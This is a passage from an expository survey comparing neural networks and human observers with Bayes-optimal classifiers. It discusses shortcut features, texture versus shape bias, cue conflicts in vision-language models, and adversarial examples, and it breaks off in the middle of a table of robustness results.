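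People had to find a coin in a pond, given the splashes it had made. In one experiment, they practised with two priors and two levels of scatter, then scored about 0.5 on a combination of prior and scatter they had not seen. In another experiment, the level of scatter was new. People who had practised with low and high scatter had a median score of 0.84 on medium scatter, while those who had practised with low and medium had a median of 0.40 on high scatter. These scores come from the larger of two samples. The smaller one gave similar medians, 0.85 and 0.35, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.08).

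Many people in the second experiment relied almost entirely on the splashes, with weights of around 98%. At that level, a small error in the weight implies a very different prior, which makes the scores less reliable, so Lin and colleagues excluded people with extreme scores. They favor the interpretation that people learn an approximation to Bayesian inference that works within the range of their experience and less well beyond it. Two alternatives, a simple straight-line rule and a memory of past examples, fitted the data worse than a Bayesian model.

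Transfer tests are also useful for trained models, whose training scores cannot reveal a rule that fails on new inputs.

### When thinking has a cost

Falling short of the ideal observer may be sensible if finding the ideal answer takes more time and computation than it is worth. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). The researcher specifies the problem, the operations a mind can perform and the time and computation each one takes. The researcher then compares the mind's behavior with the procedure that best balances the value of its results against the resources it uses, rather than with the most accurate procedure.

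Suppose the posterior gives 70% to one answer and 30% to another. An ideal observer always chooses the first and is right 70% of the time. Now suppose a person cannot compute the posterior and can only draw samples from it and go with the majority. She will be right 58% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, and 66% with nine. If the effort of drawing each sample is equivalent to losing two percentage points of accuracy, she does best to stop at one, even though she will be right only 58% of the time. If the effort is equivalent to losing half a point, nine samples are best, and stopping at one is too soon.

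The weakness of this approach is that the researcher may not know the cost. Any value between about 1.7 and 8 points would justify stopping at one sample. Someone who chooses the cost after seeing the behaviour can excuse almost any error, much as a suitable loss function can justify a goalkeeper's dive. Rahnev and Denison note that people may want to save time or energy, or to avoid boredom, and that fully accounting for such motives would require a loss function covering our whole evolutionary history. They say that nobody can currently specify these costs, though they do not want researchers to stop exploring them.

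In a commentary on their survey, Summerfield and Li (2018) agree that asking whether people are optimal is the wrong question, but still want to know why perception is distorted. They suggest that the distortions make coding and computation more efficient. This could well be right for some distortions, but each case needs evidence about the time or other resources the computation uses, and that evidence has to be independent of the error being explained. For instance, if drawing samples takes time, raising the reward for accuracy should make people slower and more accurate, by amounts a researcher can predict.

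A sampling model also predicts the pattern of errors, and Stengård and van den Berg tested one on their ellipse data. It fitted much better than a model of a flawless Bayesian observer but clearly worse than a model of one with general imperfections, so limited sampling did not fully explain the errors.

Developers can count a trained network's parameters and the arithmetic operations behind each answer, so they have less room to invent a computational limit to explain its errors. But a small network that does as well as its size allows may still be worse than optimal on its training distribution. Its limited size explains the shortfall and suggests that a larger network might help, but it doesn't make the small network's answers any better.

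### What changes with a trained network

Several of the steps are much easier with networks than with people. Developers know the training data and the loss function, and they can run millions of trials without fatigue or boredom affecting the results. They can also retrain a network with one thing changed, as Rideaux and Welchman did when they reversed the link between contrast and speed. Researchers can't do the same with a person's lifetime of experience. Retraining requires several copies for each condition, because random starting values also affect behaviour. It is often too expensive for the largest models, and researchers outside the company may not have the training data.

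The optimal answer is usually harder to compute than in these vision experiments, where the stimuli vary in one or two ways, such as tilt or speed, and researchers can write down a likelihood. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and nobody knows how probable each combination of them is for a wolf or a dog. One solution is to train networks on artificial images from a known distribution, though the results may not carry over to real photographs. Another is to compare models. If a second model receives the same information and makes fewer errors on the training distribution, the first is worse than optimal. This doesn't show that the second model is optimal, since a still better one may exist.

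The intended loss function can also be harder to establish. Acerbi and colleagues told people to find the child who threw the ball and kept a score of their successes, so everyone knew what counted as a good answer. The developers, owners and users of a trained model may want different things from it, or may never have considered the case in which it surprises them. Researchers can still test whether the model is optimal for its training objective, but they cannot say whether it is optimal for its intended use until someone settles what that use is.

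## Shortcut features compared with the optimal classifier

A neural network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scans, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this case as an example of *shortcut features*, which are easy to extract and predict the label in training but not reliably elsewhere.

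Yet the hospital is real evidence. If pneumonia is four times as common at one hospital as at another, a doctor reading an unclear scan should take that into account. The *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which has the lowest possible error rate for a given distribution of inputs and labels, would also use the token if it added information to what the lungs showed. A network can therefore use a shortcut without making a mistake, but it misuses its evidence when it relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does.

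*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes defining a spurious feature as one that, in training but not in deployment, carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. Under this definition, any classifier that computes the correct posterior for the training distribution must use the spurious feature.

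Sometimes the training data give no reason to prefer one feature over the other, as when every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on pictures of stars and moons that always appeared in different corners, and it learned to classify by location instead of shape. Measuring over-reliance requires data for which the optimal classifier gives each feature a definite weight.

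### A shortcut with a known optimum

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) created artificial data of this kind in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Within a class, each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve's centre is positive for class +1 and the matching negative value for class −1. A feature's *predictivity* is how often its sign matches the class. A predictivity of 0.90 for the core feature puts its centres at ±1.28, and 0.85 for the shortcut puts its centres at ±1.04. The two features are correlated at 0.6 within each class, so when one is unusually high, the other tends to be high too.

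The optimal classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the total. If the positive centres are μ<sub>c</sub> for the core feature and μ<sub>s</sub> for the shortcut, and the correlation is *r*, the weights are

core weight = (μ<sub>c</sub> − *r*μ<sub>s</sub>) / (1 − *r*²)

shortcut weight = (μ<sub>s</sub> − *r*μ<sub>c</sub>) / (1 − *r*²).

The optimal weights here are about 1.03 for the core feature and 0.42 for the shortcut. They would be 1.28 and 1.04 if the two features' noise were uncorrelated. The correlation reduces the shortcut's weight more because the shortcut tends to be wrong in the same cases as the core feature. If the shortcut's predictivity were about 0.78, its weight would be zero, even though it would still identify the class 78% of the time by itself. Below that, its weight becomes negative, because the shortcut is then most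 useful for cancelling the noise it shares with the core feature. How much a model should rely on a feature therefore depends on more than how well that feature predicts the label by itself.

The next table compares four classifiers on these data. In the last column, the shortcut has become random noise, unrelated to the class or the core feature.

| Classifier | Accuracy in training | Accuracy once the shortcut is random |
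|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Optimal weights | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| Equal weights | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| Shortcut only | 85.0% | 50.0% |

Giving the features equal weight lowers accuracy in training by only half a percentage point relative to the optimal classifier, and is still slightly more accurate than ignoring the shortcut. The larger loss comes when the shortcut stops working. The optimal classifier also loses accuracy then, but because the distribution has changed, not because it misused the training evidence.

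Hermann and colleagues measured over-reliance by testing each classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. Their reliance score is −1 if the answers follow only the core feature and 1 if they follow only the shortcut. A model's *shortcut bias* is its score minus the optimal classifier's. With the weights above, the optimal classifier scores about −0.67 and the equal-weight classifier about −0.19, so the equal-weight classifier has a shortcut bias of 0.48.

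### What the trained networks did

Hermann and colleagues spread the two hidden numbers over the networks' 100 inputs, which let them vary each feature's *availability*, or how easily a model can extract and use it. In most of the experiments, they made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input, in some cases by a factor 64 times the core feature's. An ideal observer could divide by the same factor, so the scaling adds no information and doesn't change the optimal answers.

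When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, the trained networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In the example Hermann and colleagues illustrate, the shortcut bias was 0.53.

Deeper networks had a larger bias when trained on the same data. Linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, had relatively little bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear one. When the core feature was hidden behind several layers of random nonlinear transformations, the networks again favoured the feature that was easier to recover.

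Because the optimum is known, these results show that the networks misused evidence. They were worse than optimal on their own training distribution, though the table suggests that the loss of accuracy could be too small to notice.

Hermann and colleagues then encoded the features in pictures, using the colour of a square for the core feature and the colour of a circle for the shortcut. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, and varied the size of the circle. The network relied more on the circle as it got larger, and when the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards it even if it was less predictive than the square. Size should not have mattered, since an ideal observer can read a colour from either shape.

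This may help to explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. In another test, researchers trained ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that combined birds with separate backgrounds. As they made the background more predictive, the network did better when bird and background matched and worse when they conflicted. Both changes were larger than in an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird or removing parts of the background or its colour made the network rely more on the bird.

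The evidence from birds is weaker than the evidence from artificial data because the optimum in the bird comparison accounts for how well birds and backgrounds predict the label, but not for how hard each is to recognise. If a bird is small or partly hidden, the picture contains less information about it, so a sensible observer would give the background more weight.

### Why availability matters to a network

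Hermann and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. Training a very wide network is approximately equivalent to predicting each new answer from the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity, the *neural tangent kernel*. Using this approximation for networks with one hidden layer, they proved that linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature. In networks with ReLU units, which are nonlinear and output zero for any negative input, the feature with the larger product of availability and μ has more influence. With centres of 1.28 and 1.04, the shortcut would have more influence once its availability was more than 1.24 times the core feature's.

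The proof needs strong assumptions. It replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler quadratic function and treats the variation within each class as small. If that variation were small, both features would identify the class almost perfectly, which the features in the experiments do not. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure of sensitivity, so the theory predicts the direction of the bias much better than its size.

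Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the assumption of small variation "somewhat risky" and do without it. They studied linear networks trained on clusters of examples, most of which contained the shortcut. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the weight given to the direction of each cluster is

(share × distance) / (variance + share × distance²),

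where the share is the cluster's fraction of the data, the distance is how far its centre lies from zero, and the variance is the average within clusters. If distance and variance are both 1, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. If the variance is only 0.001, both weights are close to 1 and the imbalance hardly matters.

Lim and colleagues therefore find that linear networks rely on shortcuts, while Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks rely on them little more than is optimal. The two results are compatible because Lim and colleagues' formula describes the best linear function for the training distribution. A linear network that gives the common cluster five times as much weight relies on the shortcut only as much as that function does.

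The strength of the bias also varies with the type of network. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on features that each depended on whether a hidden subset of bits contained an odd number of ones. Longer strings of bits made a feature less available. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, handled noisy features better than simple fully connected networks did, but had more trouble learning complex features, even highly predictive ones. The same preference for simplicity can therefore protect a network from noise and keep it from learning the best feature. Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks and used different training settings, so the comparison cannot show that the architecture alone was responsible.

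### The texture of an elephant and the shape of a cat

Much of the debate about shortcuts in vision concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They tested people and networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on these images. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network.

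Texture is very informative in ImageNet, so an optimal classifier would use it a great deal, although many researchers took networks' reliance on it as a defect. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the correct label in its top five guesses for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. This network chose the shape 81% of the time on cue-conflict images, but its top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 82.6%. A third network was trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs, then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. Its top-one accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 76.1% for the original ResNet-50. This slight improvement suggests that the original was not optimal, although the additional training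 images could also explain it.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether the networks depended mainly on texture. They point out that the texture in cue-conflict images also covered the background, which strengthened its signal, and that the texture retained some colour and local shape. The human participants answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

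Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time instead of setting features against each other. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts the shapes of parts. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each observer kept. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

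| Observer | Texture smoothed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 depended most on local shape, and that better training greatly reduced this dependence without changing the architecture. They also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. We would expect this if networks adapt to whichever features are informative in their training data.

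Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds artificial edges absent from the network's training pictures. Accuracy may also fall either because the altered picture contains less information or because the network fails to use what remains. The human results help separate these causes. People kept 76% of their accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle, so the shuffled pictures must still have contained much information that the basic ResNet-50 did not use. But the network had never trained on shuffled pictures, so this does not show that it was worse than optimal on its training distribution.

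Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also criticise the usual score, because it gives the same shape preference to a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%. They made clearer images that show shape and texture separately, and scored models by how highly they ranked the correct label among all their labels. ResNet-50's texture preference (0.5 means no preference) was 0.77 on the old images but 0.49 on the new ones. The new result depends partly on the choice of ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, and a different selection could shift it.

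### Vision-language models

Many current systems combine an image network with a language model so that people can ask questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original cue-conflict images to many such models. When the models had to pick a label from a list, they chose the shape between 53% and 74% of the time. Changing the wording of the question could move a model's preference for shape as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Language seems to affect training too. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained with guidance from language relied less on texture and more on shape.

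*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open-weight models on seven other conflicts, such as left against right and an object against a word written over it. Most preferences varied widely. Within the Qwen3.5 family alone, models chose the object over the word between 29.4% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for people. Instructions could make the tested models follow the word more than 98% of the time, but had much less effect on the choice between foreground and background.

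The paper describes such biases as "neither good nor bad per se", because reading text is useful in a scanned document and harmful when someone has stuck a misleading label on an object. It also reports that the models' probabilities did not reflect the uncertainty between the conflicting cues. This failure is easier to criticize than the choice of one cue over the other, because a model has no good reason to be confident in one answer when a picture shows two equally clear objects side by side and the question does not favour either.

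*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) compared 26 vision-language models on full-colour pictures and on white silhouettes against a black background. The drop in accuracy varied widely, although the paper reports a universal collapse without texture and colour. Across 16 open-weight models, average accuracy fell from 41.4% to 6.2% on one set of everyday objects, but only from 47.5% to 46.5% on a set of thin objects. On pictures of Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1 fell from 79% to 49%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 27%.

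Even an optimal classifier would do worse on silhouettes, since they contain less information. Baranwal and colleagues did not estimate how much worse, and they acknowledge that shrinking the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels may have caused some of the errors. The large falls in accuracy show that many models recognise silhouettes poorly, but not that those models gave texture too much weight in ordinary photographs.

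### Can a cue conflict reveal a flaw?

The best answer to a picture of a cat with elephant skin depends on how the picture was made. "Cat" is right if someone painted elephant skin onto a photograph of a cat, and "elephant" is right if someone cut a photograph of elephant skin into the shape of a cat. ImageNet contains almost no pictures of either kind, so it can't be used to tell which is more common. Geirhos and colleagues told their human participants that there was "no right or wrong answer", and Gavrikov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that either label would be correct on information alone. The original images therefore measure a preference, and calling that preference a flaw requires a further claim about what the model is for. Someone who wants a classifier to name objects as people do can reasonably object to "elephant" on the basis of that intended use.

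In the data of Hermann and colleagues, the optimal weights for ordinary pictures also apply to conflicting ones, because the bell curves give every combination of features some probability. Research on human vision suggests that this may not hold elsewhere. When two cues differ slightly, people often combine them according to their reliability. When the difference is large, they may discount the more discrepant cue, as *Enhancement of visual cues to self-motion during a visual/vestibular conflict* explains. In *Image statistics determine the integration of visual cues to motion-in-depth*, people who saw strongly conflicting cues to an object's movement in depth perceived the object as changing size, an interpretation that reconciles the cues.

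Small conflicts between cues are more informative, but the direction in which people's answers shift still doesn't show whether they combine the cues optimally. *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration* stresses that an observer who never combines the cues can show the same average shift as one who does so optimally. Suppose one cue has a noise variance of 1 and the other a variance of 4. The optimal combination weights them 80% and 20% and has a variance of 0.8. An observer who uses the better cue on 80% of trials and the worse one on the rest gives the same average answer, but with a variance of about 1.6. To test a network similarly, researchers would change shape or texture slightly and check whether having both cues improves its performance as much as optimal combination would.

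Large conflicts can also be informative if the researchers control everything the observer learns about the objects. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar objects into five categories. In one set of experiments, the object's shape and a second feature, such as the colour of one segment, both predicted the category perfectly. When the two features conflicted, an ideal observer that started with no preference and learned from the same examples was about evenly split in all but one experiment. In that experiment, the second feature was a coloured patch at a particular location, and the empty background at the other possible locations was further evidence for the category the patch indicated.

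People mostly relied on shape, even when only 80% of the training examples had an informative shape and all of them had the other feature. When the other feature was the colour of the whole object, some people learned the colour and others the shape, but they generally did not learn both. The networks tended to rely on the other feature, and relied on it more when it became more predictive, even if earlier training had biased them towards shape.

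Compared with this ideal observer, both people and networks used too little of the evidence, so resembling people would not have shown that a network was using the features well. But the ideal observer began with no prior, whereas the participants had spent their lives among objects they could usually recognise by shape. Their preference for shape may work well in everyday life, even though it was a poor guide to these objects.

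## Adversarial examples compared with the optimal classifier

When a network relies on a background or a texture, a person can usually see the feature that misled it. An *adversarial example* is more puzzling. It is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model change its answer. To make one from a photograph of a dog, an attacker calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the network's score for "aeroplane", makes those changes and repeats, keeping the total change below a set limit. People still see a dog, but the network labels the picture an aeroplane.

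This looks like a clear misuse of evidence, but it may not be if the same trick would work on the best possible classifier. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists, meaning one whose answers survive small changes to the input.
- Finding a robust classifier takes too much training data.
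- The data are sufficient, but the computation would take too long.
- Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

People recognise images well and are hard to fool with small changes, which is evidence against the first explanation. Bubeck and colleagues gave evidence against the second by proving that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from relatively few examples. They also showed that the third is possible by constructing an artificial task for which a robust classifier exists. A simple linear classifier learns this task quickly, but any learner that works from averages over its data, as most training methods do, would need an impossibly large number of steps to find the robust one. Nobody knows whether classifying photographs resembles this task.

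The list leaves out the possibility that a robust classifier exists but is less accurate than a fragile one. If the most accurate classifier is fragile, a fragile network may be using its evidence well.

### Predictive features that people overlook

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they use real evidence that people do not. They define a feature as any number *f*(*x*) computed from an image *x*. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive. A useful feature is *robust* if this average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image, and *non-robust* otherwise.

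Suppose a faint pattern of pixels has a strength of +0.01 in every image of a dog and −0.01 in every image of a cat. The pattern identifies the animal perfectly, but a change of just over 0.01 reverses its sign. Training that rewards only accuracy does not favor a classifier that uses ears or tails over one that uses this pattern.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They started with a network that had gone through *adversarial training*, in which the training images are attacked at every step. For each training photograph, they took another photograph at random and altered it until it produced the same activations in this network's last internal layer as the first. They gave the altered picture the first photograph's label. Features that the robust network did not use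 still came from the random photograph, so they no longer predicted the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

They then trained new networks on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs, with and without attacks. They measured the size of an attack as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2 steps out of 255.

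| Training | No attack | Attacks up to 0.25 | Attacks up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust-only pictures, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control pictures, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinary network much more robust, so the data must be part of the cause. But the network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one.

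In the second experiment, the researchers altered the images slightly and replaced the labels. They might take a picture of a dog, change it just enough for an ordinary network to answer "cat", and label it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, when random guessing would get 10%. With nine broad categories from ImageNet, the figure was 87.9%.

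The random labels in this version left open the possibility that the network was learning from visible features, which Gabriel Goh investigated. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain how this could happen using a visible feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling makes the feature useless, but an attack that moves each image 0.1 towards its new label makes it slightly predictive again.

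Another version of the experiment rules out this possibility by giving every image in a category the same wrong label. All the cats became "deer", for instance, and all the dogs became "frog". A network that learned from visible features would call an ordinary cat a deer. Instead, the new network labelled 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 64.4% when the experiment used ImageNet categories. The slight changes to the images must have contained real information about what cats and dogs look like.

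This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If both networks learned the same fragile features from the data, an attack on those features will work on both.

### Attacks that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples are mere flaws in a network, though many readers took the paper's title to mean that none are. Nakkiran (2019) constructed such examples in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for changes that fool one network but not ten others trained from different starting values. With changes limited to 8 steps out of 255 for each colour value, these attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary attacks fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

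Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using one fixed wrong label for each category. A network trained on his adversarial examples classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on examples from ordinary attacks. The network trained on his examples had learned the visible features and attached the wrong labels to them, so it classified most cats as deer. His changes to the images had fooled the original network but contained nothing useful about the categories.

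Nakkiran also gave an example with no fragile features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 to the pixels were then enough to reverse its answer on almost any new image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, before it memorized the wrong labels.

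An ideal observer who knew that a tenth of the labels were wrong would not have fitted the wrong ones, so the network misused its evidence here. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the examples. They replied that their claim had been that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but fragile features would remain, and that they had never denied that adversarial examples can be bugs.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 network are of each kind. They trained four more networks from different starting values and recorded how far each successful attack moved the average output of those four. A score of 1 means the average output moved as far as it would between real photographs of the two categories, while a score near 0 means the attack exploited a flaw peculiar to the first network.

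| Largest change to any colour value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks mostly exploited flaws specific to one network, while the stronger ones mostly changed features that all the networks used. The exact share of each kind depends on the cut-off. At 3/255, for example, only 14.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.01. These shares also describe what the standard attack finds rather than how many flaws a network has, since Nakkiran's method could find a flaw for almost every image at 8/255.

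The two weaknesses respond to different remedies, which is good evidence that they are distinct. Crawford and colleagues tried *sharpness-aware minimization*, a training method that favours networks that still perform well after small changes to their weights. At 1/255, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

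Another explanation for adversarial examples is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has internal units by letting their representations overlap. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the overlaps do little harm, but an attacker can activate many features slightly. If fifty features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the activation of "cat".

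Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Making the features rarer increased the overlap between them, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the overlap. The evidence from a real image-recognition network is only indirect, because nobody yet knows how to control the overlap there. If Gorton and Lewis are right, some of the fragility comes from limited size, and a larger network might be more robust.

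### Useful in training, harmful elsewhere

Fragile features also occur in medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeats the random relabelling experiment on five medical datasets. A network trained only on the relabelled images reached 81.6% on a pneumonia task, against 50% for guessing, and 59.2% on a set of tissue images, against 11% for guessing.

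On the tissue images, a network with ordinary training was right 88.6% of the time and one with adversarial training 76.1%. When the researchers added blur, noise and other distortions to the test images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained one's to 45.8%. Shortcut features produce this pattern. The fragile features seem to be good evidence on the training distribution but bad evidence once the images change, so a hospital's choice between the two networks depends on how consistent its images are. The distortions were artificial, though, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

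How useful these features are also seems to depend on the type of training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that features extracted from adversarial examples worked well for networks that learn from labels but poorly for networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. Robust features were useful to both, so Li and colleagues consider the fragile ones closer to shortcuts.

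Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that fragile features can mislead a network even when nobody has attacked the image. On 4.3% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, a robust 50-layer network was right and an ordinary one was wrong, while the reverse was true on 10.0%. When the researchers filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network correctly classified 31.8% of the photographs that only the robust network had originally got right.

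This evidence is weaker than it appears. The group contained only photographs that the ordinary network got wrong, so any change to them could only improve its score. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group, but about as many new ones entered it. This would happen if many of them were borderline cases, some of which even an optimal classifier gets wrong.

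### Pictures with a known optimum

None of these experiments compares a network with the optimal classifier, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) avoided this problem by generating images from distributions they had specified themselves. Their method is similar to that of the 2002 study, led by Yair Weiss, that explained motion illusions with an ideal observer.

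They began with real photographs of faces, divided into two classes such as smiling and not smiling, and fitted a statistical model to each class. The model is a mixture of many bell curves. Each one is broad in ten directions, which capture the main ways similar faces differ, and narrow in all the others, which capture only slight noise. Each bell curve is therefore shaped like a thin, flat sheet in the space of all possible pictures, and many sheets together approximate a curved surface.

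Richardson and Weiss then drew new pictures from the two models and used these for training and testing. They could calculate how probable any picture was under each model, and the classes were equally common, so the optimal classifier picks the class whose model gives the picture the higher probability. They made twelve datasets of faces and three of handwritten digits. The optimal classifier was almost 100% accurate on all of them.

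### When the optimal classifier is robust

The optimal classifier's robustness depends on how the narrowest directions in the two classes compare. In the simplest case, each class is a round cloud of points with the same small spread, and the optimal boundary lies halfway between the centres. Nearly every point is close to its own centre, so an attacker has to move it about half the distance between the centres to change its classification. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, which counts against the theory that adversarial examples are inevitable whenever inputs have many dimensions.

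For the thin sheets, the proof assumes that the noise is equally small around every sheet and that all sheets have the same spreads along their broad directions. As the noise shrinks, the optimal rule becomes choosing the class with the nearest sheet. Suppose sheets from different classes are at least a distance *d* apart. A picture from the first class lies almost on its own sheet and at least *d* from any sheet in the second class. Changing the picture by less than *d*/2 leaves it less than *d*/2 from its own sheet and more than *d*/2 from every sheet in the second class, so the answer stays the same.

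The optimal classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples if one class barely varies in some direction and the other varies much more. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the first class and 1 in the second. The optimal rule is to answer "first class" only when the measurement is within about 0.03 of zero. It is right 98.7% of the time, but an attacker can reverse its answer for practically any member of the first class by changing the measurement by about 0.03.

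The rule is correct given the evidence. A measurement of 0.04 is four standard deviations from the average of the first class but ordinary for the second, so it is about 30 times as probable under the second. The proof for pictures generalizes this by showing that, as the variation of the first class in its narrowest direction shrinks to zero, a tiny step in that direction makes a picture almost impossible under the first class but hardly changes its probability under the second.

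Richardson and Weiss checked both results by making two versions of each dataset. In the symmetric version, every bell curve had the same slight noise. In the asymmetric version, they added one much noisier bell curve to each class. They measured the average change needed to make the optimal classifier switch its answer. In face images, changes smaller than 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of around 3 made the face look clearly different.

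Fooling the optimal classifier that tells men from women took an average change of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. For telling a 0 from a 6, the figures were 3.0 and 0.5. One extra component in each class was therefore enough to make the optimal classifier easy to fool.

### What the trained networks did

The symmetric datasets are the decisive test because their optimal classifier is accurate and robust. Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional network on each of the fifteen datasets. All fifteen networks classified new pictures accurately, but small changes to those pictures could fool every network.

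The researchers also trained two kinds of support vector machine, an older type of classifier whose boundary is chosen to leave the widest gap between the classes. The linear kind can only have a flat boundary, while the kernel kind compares each new picture with stored examples, so its boundary can curve. The table gives the average change needed to fool each classifier on five of the tasks.

| Task | Optimal | Network | Linear machine | Kernel machine |
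|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
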